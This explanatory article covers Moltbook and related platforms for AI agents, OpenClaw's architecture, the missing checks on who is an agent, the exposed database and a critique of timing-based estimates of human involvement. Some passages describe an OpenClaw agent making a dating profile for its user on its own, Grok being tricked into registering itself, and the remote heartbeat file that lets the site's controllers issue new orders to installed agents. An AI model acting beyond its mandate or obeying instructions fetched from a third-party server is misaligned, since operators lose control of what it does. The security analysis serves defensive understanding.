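# Internet Platforms for AI Agents and the Problem of Confirming That Their Users Are Agents

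## Platforms built for AI agents and how an account is opened on them

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to decide on and carry out actions over several steps, such as reading a website and posting a reply there. In early 2026, several websites opened that were intended for agents rather than people. The best known is Moltbook, a discussion forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Its rules allow only agents to post, comment and vote, though people may read. Agents can hire other agents or people on two job markets, ClawTasks and RentAHuman.

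All three sites at first accepted newcomers' claims to be agents without checking them. A person could join as an agent by sending the requests an agent would send, and so could a script, a program that follows fixed rules and does not reason about what it reads. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACAPTCHA*, call the missing safeguard entity-type verification, which means checking what a participant is rather than which account it uses. Its absence affects anybody who relies on the label "agent". Researchers have treated Moltbook's posts as evidence of how agents behave among themselves, but a post typed by a person is not evidence of that. On a job market, the label is relevant to who is paying and who is responsible for the job.

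### How an OpenClaw agent works

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. The software was called Moltbot for a few days in January 2026, which is where the forum got its name. An operator, the person or organisation that sets up an agent and can instruct it, installs OpenClaw on a computer and talks to it through an ordinary messaging app.

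The language model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. It takes in text and returns text, but on its own it cannot open a web page or retain anything from one call to the next. OpenClaw supplies these abilities. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) divides OpenClaw into three parts: a gateway that manages connections and runs tools, skills that explain particular tasks in plain text, and a scheduler called the heartbeat. When there is a task to do, the gateway combines several files into one long text and sends it to the model. If the reply calls for a tool, such as a command that fetches a web page, the gateway runs the command and returns the result to the model. This exchange continues until the task ends.

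The files sit in a folder on the operator's machine. According to *Agent workspace*, a page of OpenClaw's official documentation, SOUL.md sets out the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, and the gateway loads it in every session. Other files hold the agent's name, its standing orders and notes about its operator. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by the research group Bau Lab about its own agents, describes the files as a scaffold that gives a model "persistent identity, memory, and capabilities". Because the files are ordinary text, an operator can rewrite SOUL.md in a few minutes. The operator can also swap the model for another company's. The Moltbook account keeps its name and history after either change.

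Memory also works through files. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inspected the full configuration of one representative Moltbook agent, Corvus, and found three layers of memory. The text of the current session disappears when the session ends. A daily log keeps only what the agent writes into it, and a curated file, MEMORY.md, holds long-term facts. What the agent reads on Moltbook enters only the session text, so the agent keeps nothing from another account's post after the session unless it makes a note.

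The same inspection measured how much text the model receives before it writes. For Corvus, the fixed part came to about 25,300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one): roughly 9,600 of general instructions, 8,000 describing tools, 3,400 from the workspace files, 3,750 recording the agent's dealings on Moltbook and 500 of directions fresh from Moltbook's server. A 200-token post that the agent might be replying to makes up less than 0.8% of the total. These figures come from one agent, and they don't measure how much each part influences the reply, since a model can base its reply almost entirely on the last few lines of its input. But they show how much of an agent's input was written in advance by the OpenClaw project, the operator or the people who run Moltbook.

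The heartbeat lets an agent act when nobody has written to it. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, a documentation page from May 2026, gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour for some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models. At each beat, the gateway sends the model a standing prompt to read a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a short code and the gateway drops the reply. Operators can change the interval, limit beats to certain hours, or trigger one by hand. The gateway also delays a beat while the agent is busy. An agent on a heartbeat therefore acts at fairly regular intervals, but the gaps vary for reasons unrelated to whether a person is typing.

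By November 2026 OpenClaw had retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains how an upgrade turns each existing heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job. A new installation still starts with a check every 30 minutes. The studies of Moltbook's first months predate the change.

### Joining Moltbook at its launch

Moltbook spread through a skill file, a text file of instructions for agents on how to use a service. The programmer Willison (2026) recorded the sign-up page on 30 January, two days after the launch, in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*.

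The operator first sent the agent one line asking it to read skill.md on Moltbook's site and follow the instructions there. The file contained commands for downloading Moltbook's instructions to the agent's folder, then for registering an account, reading and writing posts, and opening new sections of the forum, which Moltbook calls submolts. The commands used curl, a standard tool for sending web requests from a command line. The site checked nothing at this stage because it had only received a request for a public text file that any browser can open.

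The agent then registered with a single unauthenticated call to the site's API, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. An API is an interface through which programs send requests to a service, and "unauthenticated" means that the caller presents no credentials. The agent received an API key, a secret string that lets its holder act as the account. The server did not test whether a language model had composed the request, so a person could register the same way by pasting a curl command into a terminal. The server also did not limit the number of accounts. Researchers at the security firm Wiz, whom MediaPost quoted, wrote that anyone could register millions of agents "with a simple loop and no rate limiting".

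Only the last step called for a human. The agent passed its operator a claim link, and the operator posted a message on X to prove ownership. Zerhoudi and colleagues also mention an email confirmation, which Moltbook may have added later, since the page that Willison recorded does not show one. The post linked the Moltbook account to whoever controlled an X account. This is weak evidence of a human, because software can run an X account too. Gizmodo reported that a security researcher, O'Reilly, had tricked Grok, the chatbot that answers users on X, into creating and verifying its own Moltbook account. The claim step also did not check for an agent, so an operator who meant to type every post by hand could complete it in the same way as one with a working agent.

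Few operators verified their agents' accounts by claiming them. When Moltbook was advertising more than 1.5 million agents, O'Reilly put the number of verified accounts at just over 16,000, or about 1%. It is less clear what an unclaimed account could do. Moltbook presented claiming as a condition of posting, while *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human operator as optional. For *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) collected posts and comments from 55,932 accounts over fourteen days, more than three times the number O'Reilly gave for verified accounts. This suggests that unclaimed accounts could take part, but the comparison is inconclusive because operators were still claiming accounts during those days.

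Posting from an account required only its key. Li notes that anyone with the key could post as the agent, and the server had no way to distinguish model-generated text from text typed by a person.

The skill file also had the agent add Moltbook to its heartbeat checklist. When at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent would fetch another file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follow the instructions in it. Willison warned that whoever controlled the site, legitimately or not, could give new orders to every agent that had installed the skill. On 5 February Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes, a date Zerhoudi and colleagues established from archived copies of the file. The heartbeat gave the forum much of its traffic, but the server did not require it, and accounts that skipped it could still post.

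### Two markets where agents hire

ClawTasks is a market for bounties, which are paid tasks that anyone on the site can see and take up. Agents are supposed to both post the tasks and do them, with payment in cryptocurrency, but opening an account requires no proof that the user is an agent. Xu and colleagues list ClawTasks with Moltbook and RentAHuman among platforms that have no mechanism for confirming that their users are genuine agents. A person could therefore post or take up tasks on ClawTasks while passing as an agent.

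On RentAHuman, AI agents hire people to do physical tasks that software cannot do. People sign up to offer their labour, and employers submit jobs through the web page or a programmatic channel, using either an API key or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Use of the programmatic channel shows that a program submitted the job, but not that the program originated it, since a person can write the advertisement and send it with a few lines of code.

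### Which account, whose account, and what is acting

Discussions of "verified" agents often conflate three questions: which account this is, who operates it, and whether a person, a script or an agent is acting through it. Evidence that helps answer one question may be useless for the others.

An API key identifies the account. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calls such a key effectively an agent's proof of identity. The proof is good only while the key stays secret, because the server cannot distinguish a stranger with a valid key from the account's rightful holder. Within days of Moltbook's launch, an exposed database had made about 1.5 million of its keys accessible to strangers.

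The claim on X was an attempt to identify the operator by attaching a name to the account, but people on X may use pseudonyms, and one operator may own any number of agents. Fortune (2026) reported that Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents.

A secure key and a real operator name don't show whether an AI agent is operating the account. In the same Fortune report, Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote that the platform had "no mechanism to verify whether an 'agent' was actually AI". Xu and colleagues explain more generally that one operator can enrol a person, a script and an agent with the same service, and all three receive identical login tokens. Making the credential harder to forge doesn't help, because even a perfect digital signature shows only which key signed the message. A company that has proved its name may still be paying an employee to write its agent's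 posts, and an account that nobody ever claimed may belong to an agent that runs by itself.

### How much the operator contributes

Even if the participant is an agent, a reader may want to know how much of a given post came from its operator, and that amount can vary.

At one end, a person writes the text and either posts it with the account's API key or has the agent publish it word for word, so the model contributes nothing to the content. Next, an operator prompts the agent for each post, for example by telling it to write something about machine consciousness and publish it now. The operator chooses the subject and timing but leaves the wording to the model. OpenClaw has a command suited to this, which immediately wakes the agent and passes it a line of text.

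An operator can configure an agent once and then let it work from standing instructions. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook for a week. They woke each agent every 20 minutes with a short prompt and gave all of them the same seven-step checklist, which began with reading notifications and replying to comments. Each agent went through about 400 sessions. The researchers designed the routine, but no person wrote or ordered the individual posts. When a session ran into the site's limits or the server ran short of resources, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a faster or slower pace, which affected the timing of posts but not their text.

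An agent left unattended can join platforms its operator never had in mind. In February 2026, a student who had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore platforms built for agents discovered that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible partners.

Agents that run unattended still take direction from humans, however, because each time they fetch heartbeat.md they receive instructions from the people who run Moltbook. Around 1 March, those people rewrote the file and added a line against posting just because time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts across the forum fell by 48% after the change, though they had only four days of data from that period, and a forum's traffic can fall for other reasons. An earlier cap on newcomers had also cut their first-day activity by 88%. The size of both drops suggests that the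 agents did not decide the volume of posting on their own.

These degrees describe single posts better than whole accounts. The same agent can work through its checklist all night and publish its operator's advertisement in the morning, and other users see both under the same name. The degrees are also separate from the question of whether a human or an agent is acting. An agent that posts only on command is still an agent, so it would pass even a flawless test for agents, and the test would not show whose idea the post was.

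### Moltbook's membership after the launch

Moltbook's own counter showed 32,912 agents on 30 January, when Willison looked. More than 1.6 million had registered by 5 February, according to Fortune (2026), and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* includes a copy of the home page that shows over 2.8 million.

Registering an account took one request to a server, so the counter recorded little more than the number of successful requests. Far fewer accounts were visibly active. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 120,811 accounts, about 4% of the 2.8 million registered, had written at least one post between 27 January and 9 March. Some of the rest may have commented without posting. In the hundred largest submolts, Dube and colleagues found that the number of daily active accounts peaked at 12,029 on 31 January.

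Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and said that the team would join its Superintelligence Labs. In June, Moltbook's home page listed 2,895,874 registered agents, hardly more than in the forum's first weeks, and described 206,839 of them (about 7%) as "human-verified". The forum was still running in late 2026.

That label shows only that a human has come forward as the agent's owner, not that an agent writes the posts. A person posing as an agent can easily earn it, because the procedure checks for a human owner. The other 93% of accounts are no more suspect for lacking it, since an operator may have set up a genuine agent and never followed the claim link. In February 2026, Moltbook did begin testing whether agents write the posts, using a puzzle that users must solve before a post appears, but this test is separate from the ownership check.

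## Reports of people who entered as agents, and the exposed Moltbook database

Within a week of Moltbook's launch, several people had posted there as agents and explained publicly how they did it. For "I Infiltrated Moltbook, the AI-Only Social Network Where Humans Aren't Allowed", published on 3 February 2026, Wired reporter Reece Rogers copied the curl commands from Moltbook's instructions for agents and sent them by hand. The server accepted them as it would an agent's. In *Hacking Moltbook*, an account of its own review of the site, the security firm Wiz reports that its researchers made a post with one ordinary web request and that the site displayed it as an agent's.

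In both cases there is no doubt about who wrote the post, because the author has owned up. That is rare on Moltbook.

A person could also use a real agent and dictate its posts. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* describes screenshots in which developers and cryptocurrency promoters showed that they could make their agents post whatever they wanted.

*Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026), an article in The Verge, then reported that people had probably engineered some of the site's most viral posts. It described two methods, nudging an agent towards a topic and dictating its words. One of Field's sources was Jamieson O'Reilly, the researcher who had tricked Grok into verifying a Moltbook account that O'Reilly controlled. O'Reilly suspected that people had scripted or written some of the most viral posts but had not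 investigated this, and the evidence about particular posts came from someone else.

### Where the viral screenshots came from

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, looked into the three most viral screenshots of Moltbook agents discussing private communication. He wrote on X that two of them were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and that the third showed a post that did not exist. According to Reason (2026), one of the first two showed a bot proposing that agents create their own language, and the bot's owner was marketing an app for messages between AIs.

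Fortune (2026), 9to5Mac and The Verge also reported the finding. They all relayed one person's inquiry into three images, so the number of outlets does not make the evidence stronger.

The missing post is weak evidence about who was using Moltbook. Anyone can forge a screenshot without having an account there, and an author can delete a real post after someone takes a screenshot of it. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* lists other popular posts on X that turned out to be fake, including one in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details and one about a test that asked bots to click a button 10,000 times in under a second. These show that people on X were inventing stories about Moltbook, but not that people were posting on Moltbook itself.

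The two promotional posts are better evidence, since they came from accounts on the site whose owners had something to sell. But the motive doesn't show who wrote them. An owner may have typed the post or told the agent to raise the subject. Or the agent's standing files may have described the owner's product, and the model may have taken up the theme without further prompting. Stewart told The Verge only that people seemed to have written the viral posts or at least directed them.

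The claim became more definite as others repeated it. Business Today (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review as reporting that a post shared by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which called for spaces where humans could not watch, "was written by a human pretending to be a bot". That may be true, but it goes further than Stewart's finding, which linked posts to owners and their products.

However, a test by the writer Scott Alexander makes it plausible that agents wrote a good deal of Moltbook. He connected an agent to the forum and found that its posts read much like the others there, although the test can't show who wrote those other posts. Platformer, which reported the test, also pointed out that Claude, the Anthropic model behind many of the agents, has a documented tendency to drift into talk about consciousness when copies of it converse. A model can therefore produce the strange material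 that made Moltbook famous, so strangeness is not a sign of a human author.

### The open database

On 31 January, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that O'Reilly had found Moltbook's database open to the public. The database included the secret API key of every agent registered on the site, so a stranger could have posted as any of them.

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. A site built this way includes a Supabase key in the code it sends to every visitor's browser. This is normal and safe as long as the owner has set rules on which records someone with the key may read or change. Moltbook had either never turned the rules on or never defined any, so the public key gave access to the whole database. Matt Schlicht, the forum's founder, had said publicly that an AI wrote all of Moltbook's code.

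O'Reilly had already contacted Schlicht about another flaw. According to O'Reilly, Schlicht replied that he would give everything to AI and asked him to send whatever he had. A day later, Schlicht had not answered further, and O'Reilly came across the open database. Reporters at 404 Media viewed the list of keys and, with O'Reilly's permission, used the open database to change his Moltbook account. Karpathy's agent was also on the list.

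Wiz found the same flaw independently, within minutes of starting to browse the site. Its researchers counted about 4.75 million exposed records, including 1.5 million agent keys, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. A few of the conversations contained working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI's. Most of the email addresses probably did not belong to operators of agents, since 29,631 of them were in a table of people who had signed up for a forthcoming developer product.

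Visitors could also write to the database. Wiz's researchers replaced the text of an existing post with a test notice, and could not restore the original after Moltbook fixed the flaw. Until then, a stranger could have used a stolen key to post from someone else's account, or altered a post after its author published it. Wiz said this raised questions about the integrity of the posts, votes and karma scores (the forum's measure of reputation) from that period. Neither Wiz nor 404 Media reported catching anyone who had forged posts this way. But the flaw makes even a post from a well-known, honest operator's account during that period weaker evidence, because the operator may have had nothing to do with it.

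### Fixing the dates

Accounts of the episode differ by a day or more, mostly because of time zones and publication dates. Wiz's log is in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Its researchers first contacted Schlicht at 21:48 on 31 January, and Moltbook closed access to the agents' keys at 23:29. Moltbook blocked edits to posts at 00:44 on 1 February and secured the last tables at 01:00. That was 5 p.m. on 31 January on the American west coast, so both dates are correct for the securing of the last tables. Wiz published its findings on Monday 2 February, and some later accounts date the discovery itself to February.

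The timing of the shutdown is less certain. Neither 404 Media nor Wiz mentions one. VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* reports that Moltbook went offline temporarily during the repair and forced a reset of all agents' keys. Li, who later used the interruption as a natural experiment on the timing of posts, gives the most exact times. According to Li, the site went down at about 17:35 UTC on 31 January and returned at about 13:25 UTC on 3 February. Li calls this a gap of about 44 hours, but the two times are nearly 68 hours apart.

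A start at 17:35 on 1 February would give almost exactly 44 hours, and Li's introduction names 1 February as the day the site went offline. Wiz's log also supports the later date. Its researchers found at 00:31 that morning, about seven hours after the earlier start time, that they could still change live posts.

According to the corrected dates, the security hole had been closed for more than sixteen hours by 17:35 on 1 February, so Moltbook can't have gone offline to close it, although it may have needed the time to replace the keys. Li's data also include 101 comments by four very active accounts on 2 February, in the middle of the supposed outage, so either some requests were still getting through or some of the timestamps are wrong. It seems safe to say that Moltbook interrupted its service at some point between 1 and 3 February and cancelled the old keys, but the exact length of the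 interruption is uncertain.

Replacing the keys was difficult because Moltbook had no other way to recognise an account's rightful holder. BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks* explains that operators had no web login and no way to recover a password, so a reset would lock out every legitimate agent at once. O'Reilly suggested either letting holders swap an old key for a new one during a grace period or sending new keys by email. But a thief with a copied key could make the swap first, and email would work only for operators who had left an address. According to Li, operators had to restore their agents' access by hand.

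The reset made the stolen keys useless, but it didn't stop people from posing as agents, because an operator who had been typing an agent's posts could get a new key like anyone else and keep typing them.

### Eighty-eight accounts for each owner

The exposed database also contained a table of owners, which led to the most widely repeated number from the incident, 88 agents for each human owner. That figure comes from dividing the 1.5 million agents Moltbook advertised by the roughly 17,000 human owners Wiz found.

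Anyone could register accounts as fast as they liked, so the number of agents was a poor guide to the number of people taking part. Most accounts did very little. Platformer reported just over 124,000 posts when the site was claiming 1.5 million agents. Even if each post had come from a different account, more than nine in ten accounts would never have posted.

Wiz published the totals but not how the agents were spread among the owners, so the average of 88 agents per owner does not show how many a typical owner had. If 17,000 people had registered one agent each and a single program had registered the other 1,483,000, the average would still be 88.

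O'Reilly counted just over 16,000 verified accounts when Moltbook was advertising a total of about 1.5 million, and Wiz's table listed a similar number of owners, 17,000. If those owners were the people who had claimed an agent, most of them had claimed about one. Nearly 1.5 million accounts would then have had no recorded owner, and it would make little sense to divide them among the 17,000 owners. This is an inference, since the two counts may come from different hours of a busy weekend, but it fits the numbers better than the idea that 17,000 people each ran dozens of agents.

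There may also have been fewer people than listed owners. Li found 18,651 X accounts listed as owners, and 31% of them had no followers. Some of these may be spare accounts that people opened to claim more agents.

The ratio can't show that Moltbook's agents were really people, though many readers took it as proof. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, wrote that Wiz had found the vast majority of the agents to be "not autonomous at all". The ratio would be the same whether one person had set up 88 agents that run unattended on timers, 88 simple scripts, or 88 names in a database that never do anything.

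If anything, a high ratio of accounts to people is evidence that people were not typing most of the posts, because nobody can keep up 88 accounts by hand for long. Gal Nagli of Wiz described the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots", which would still make the accounts bots. Wiz separately observed that Moltbook had no way to check whether an agent was an AI, so people could pose as agents whatever the ratio was.

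The ratio weakens claims much more when they depend on the agents being independent of each other. For example, praise for a post from thousands of accounts is much weaker evidence of broad approval if one operator runs them all than if each account has its own.

### What commentators said, and what they knew

The most excited comments came early. By 30 January Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". "Takeoff" here means AI suddenly improving very fast. Elon Musk described the site as "the very early stages of the singularity", and the New York Post ran a headline about bots plotting humanity's downfall.

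When Karpathy wrote, nobody had published the database flaw or traced the screenshots. But the sign-up instructions were already public, and a programmer who read them could see that no step checked whether the user was an agent. Karpathy was reacting partly to agents that seemed to be organising themselves and discussing how to speak privately, the same subject as the posts Stewart later investigated.

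In his second comment, as Field reported, Karpathy conceded that much of the activity was garbage, listed spam, scams and security attacks, and said that many posts were "explicitly prompted and fake" to make money from advertising. He also called the site a dumpster fire and advised people not to run such software on their own computers. But he still thought that a network of individually capable agents at this scale was "simply unprecedented", although Wiz's findings had put the scale in doubt.

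On 30 January, the programmer Simon Willison called Moltbook the most interesting place on the internet. A few days later, he told The New York Times that most of its content was "complete slop". His complaint was different from Stewart's. He thought the bots were acting out science fiction stories from their training data, so the posts could be worthless as signs of machine intentions even if agents had written all of them. He still saw the site as evidence that agents had become significantly more powerful in recent months.

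The best-known name for the sceptical view comes from "Moltbook was peak AI theater", an article by Will Douglas Heaven that MIT Technology Review published on 6 February. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its main argument, that even the posts bots wrote were the result of people directing the bots. Heaven's article quotes Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which builds agents for businesses, as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction".

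A person has to install the software and give the agent its instructions, but does not have to direct each post. OpenClaw's timer wakes an agent with nobody present, and researchers have run agents on Moltbook for hundreds of sessions from a single checklist. "Theater" is a fair word for the promotional posts, but too little was known in early February to apply it to the whole forum, because nobody had measured how much the operators were doing.

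### How common it was

These cases show that people could enter Moltbook as agents and that some did, but not how many. Rogers and the Wiz researchers posted to show that it could be done, so their posts don't indicate how often other people did it. Stewart chose three screenshots because they were the most viral, and somebody with an app to sell has the most reason to interfere with viral posts. Finding that two of the three were promotional therefore doesn't show how common such posts were among the other 124,000.

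More reporting of the same kind would not have established what share of the posts came from humans. O'Reilly told The Verge that this share was "close to impossible to measure", because posts arrive through the API and the server has no record of what produced them. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies manipulation online, examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days and, as Li reports, judged whether humans or AI wrote them "fundamentally ambiguous". *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 61 days and more than 90% of the forum's 2.36 million posts, but it still could not determine whether a given agent was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one.

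## Estimating human involvement from the timing of posts

Every Moltbook post has a public timestamp, so anyone can measure the gaps between an account's posts without knowing who or what wrote them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li used these gaps to estimate how many accounts had people prompting them. The method depends on OpenClaw's heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent. An agent woken by the timer should post at fairly even intervals, but the intervals should vary much more when a person prompts it, because people do that whenever they have time or think of something.

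The study has two versions. The one dated 7 February 2026 covers 91,792 posts from 22,020 accounts. A longer version covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts over the fourteen days up to 10 February. The figures below come from the longer version unless stated otherwise. Li finished the work in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools for the analysis and warned that errors might remain. Several results changed between versions, and some of the changes affect how far the method can be trusted.

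### Measuring how regular an account is

Li's measure is the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Suppose the gaps between an account's posts are 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours, and the gaps differ from it by 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 hours. Squaring these differences, averaging them and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.14 hours, so the CoV is about 0.04. Now suppose the gaps are 0.2, 9, 0.5, 14 and 1.3 hours. The mean is 5.0 hours, the standard deviation is about 5.5 hours, and the CoV is about 1.1.

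Dividing by the mean makes the CoV measure how evenly posts are spaced, regardless of how often they occur. An account that posts exactly every ten minutes and one that posts exactly every twelve hours both have a CoV of zero. If posts come at purely random times, the CoV is about 1 in the long run, so a higher value means that posts cluster more than they would by chance.

Li calculated the CoV for every account with at least five posts. The calculation excluded gaps under one second, which might be duplicate submissions, and comments, since an agent may comment at any time in response to someone else. Li then sorted the accounts into five classes.

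| CoV | Li's class | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li called the 15.3% of accounts below 0.5 autonomous and the 54.8% above 1.0 human-influenced. The rest could be either.

These are shares of 9,838 accounts. Li could not classify the other 46,094, or 82% of the accounts in the data, because they had posted fewer than five times. Li therefore classified just under 10% of all the accounts in the study as human-influenced and under 3% as autonomous. The result does not show that people were behind more than half of Moltbook.

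The shares also depend on how many posts an account needs to qualify. In the version of 7 February, which required only three, Li found a CoV below 0.5 for 26.5% of accounts and above 1.0 for 36.8%. The higher minimum in the later version probably accounts for most of the difference, because an account with few posts can look regular by luck. Three posts have only two gaps between them, and if the timing is random, two gaps will give a CoV below 0.5 half the time. With five posts, this still happens about one time in five. The longer observation period explains little of the difference, since Li estimated that the extra days lowered the regular share by 4.7 percentage points and that newcomers raised it by 4.6.

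Some of the accounts that Li called autonomous may therefore have looked regular by chance. Of the 629 that looked regular in the first ten days, 474 posted nothing afterwards. Li thought these were experiments their operators had abandoned, which may be right, but chance also affects short-lived accounts most.

### Other causes of regular and irregular posting

A script on a timer posts at more regular intervals than any agent, so Li's method would class it as autonomous. This may have happened with a group of posts in Li's data about something called "CLAW Mint", 64% of which came from accounts with regular timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that most posts in Moltbook's largest submolt were automated commands for minting cryptocurrency tokens, and their example of such a command mints a token named "claw". If the CLAW Mint posts were similar, their regular timing came from programs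 that didn't need a language model.

Agents can also look irregular when nobody is prompting them, because an agent may decide at any heartbeat that it has nothing to post. If it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time, the CoV of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). The CoV is 0.71 if the agent posts half the time and 0.95 if it posts one time in ten. The agent has to post on more than three quarters of its wake-ups to fall below 0.5 and count as autonomous.

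Skipped posts alone can't push the CoV above 1, but downtime on the operator's computer can. If an agent posts every half hour for eight hours and then stops for sixteen because its operator has closed the laptop, its CoV is about 2.6. That is well into Li's "very irregular" class, even though nobody prompted any of the posts.

During the study, Moltbook cut the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted on every visit, with ten four-hour gaps before the change and forty 30-minute gaps after it, would have a CoV of about 1.2 and be classified as human-influenced, even though it was following its instructions.

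*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosophical study of Moltbook's agents, gives a longer list of reasons why an agent might act off schedule. Another user may mention it, it may have to retry a request that the server refused, or its operator may run out of credit with the model's provider. Irregular timing is therefore much weaker evidence of a person than regular timing is of automation. Lewis accepts that regular timing is good evidence, because hardly anybody would post exactly on the half hour, day and night, for a week.

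*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* describes accounts that were known to be run by agents but did not keep an even schedule, even though their operators wanted regular timing and watched for problems. A 20-minute timer should have given each agent 504 sessions in a week, but each completed about a hundred fewer.

Timing also differs between agent systems. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared the web requests that several agents made while browsing. The gaps between requests varied most for ChatGPT, while Claude was fast and consistent and Gemini was slow but even. The study attributed such differences mainly to the systems' design. Its figures for requests within a browsing session don't transfer to posts made hours apart, but they show that an agent's timing can be regular or irregular for reasons unrelated to human involvement.

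Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same statistic as Li and drew almost the opposite conclusion. They took the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end of their 40 days of data and measured the gaps between all their actions, including comments. Ninety-nine had a CoV above 0.7, which they classed as irregular. But the typical gap was under four minutes, and one account had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. They took this as a clear sign of automation, since a program that sends its output in bursts and then waits will have a very high CoV. Li left out comments and covered many accounts that were less active, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Still, a high CoV can't in general be a sign of human prompting if the busiest programs on the site also have one.

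The forum's overall activity also shows little sign of the four-hour rhythm. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) tested whether 220,461 comments clustered at any point in a four-hour cycle. The result was 0.03 on a scale where 0 means no clustering and 1 means that every comment falls at the same point. Individual agents could still have a heartbeat, since they start at different times and would be out of step with each other. But Li's regular accounts don't fit a four-hour cycle well either. Their median rate was 11.3 posts a day, and an agent that posts once every four hours makes only six. Some of the excess may come from the days after Moltbook shortened the interval.

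### Comparing timing with content and owners

Li had no posts of known origin and so could not check the classes directly. In the version of 7 February, Li instead compared them with other possible signs of human involvement. A language model had scored each post for features such as advertising or evidence of an assigned task, and Li had looked up the X accounts of the agents' owners. The irregular accounts looked more suspicious on both measures. The owner had no followers on X for 18.3% of the very regular accounts and 28.5% of the very irregular ones, and such owners might have opened their X accounts just for Moltbook. The average content score was 0.057 for the very regular accounts and 0.118 for the very irregular ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

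These associations were weak, but Li argued that they supported the method because the CoV would have no systematic relationship with content or owners if it reflected only random variation.

The relationship disappeared in the longer version. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both content and ownership, and the result for content was not statistically significant. Li now argued that timing, content and ownership measure different aspects of an account, so they need not agree. That may be true, since an agent can advertise its owner's product on a strict schedule, and a person can prompt an agent to write something thoughtful. But by the earlier version's reasoning, the new result should count against the method.

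Two things may explain the change. Li notes that the content check for the longer version matched set patterns in the text, which may miss subtle differences. Li also may not have looked up the owners of the added agents, since the number of owner accounts is the same in both versions even though the number of agents more than doubled. Either way, the comparison no longer supports the classes, and Li says that the main validation must come from the shutdown.

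### The shutdown as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that affects some subjects differently from others, as a deliberate experiment would. Moltbook's interruption in early February looked like a good one because the keys were reset and every operator had to restore access by hand. Li expected people who were actively prompting their agents to notice quickly and return, while unattended agents would stay silent until their operators noticed the problem.

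The result seemed to match. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the comparison comes from the earlier version of the study, in which 36.8% of accounts had a CoV above 1.0, almost the same as the 36.9% given for accounts overall. In the longer version that share is 54.8%, yet Li repeats both old percentages and the test statistic, apparently without recalculating them for the new classes. With 54.8% as the baseline, the gap would shrink from about 51 percentage points to 33, and the 87.7% might change too.

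The longer version also gives a second description of the restart that conflicts with the first. Li reclassified the accounts over short periods and found that regular accounts made up 9.2% of those active from 30 January to 2 February, 47.9% from 3 to 6 February and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February. Li attributes the jump to 47.9% to agents on a heartbeat, which needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed posting before human operators returned. Li writes elsewhere in the same version that the human-influenced accounts returned first because their operators had to reconfigure them.

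Both percentages could be correct, since irregular accounts could have dominated the first six hours and regular ones caught up over the next three days. But the explanations contradict each other. If the site cancelled every key, no agent could have resumed without its operator's help. If some agents still had working keys, the reset did not affect everyone in the way the experiment requires. Li treats an early return by either group as support for the method, so the order in which they returned cannot validate it.

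The shutdown alone may have produced the pattern. An account that posted before and after the shutdown has one very long gap in its record. If an agent otherwise posts exactly every four hours, with 52 such gaps and one of 44 hours (Li's figure for the outage), its CoV is about 1.1. It therefore counts as human-influenced, though its CoV would have been zero without the outage. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but does not mention removing the outage.

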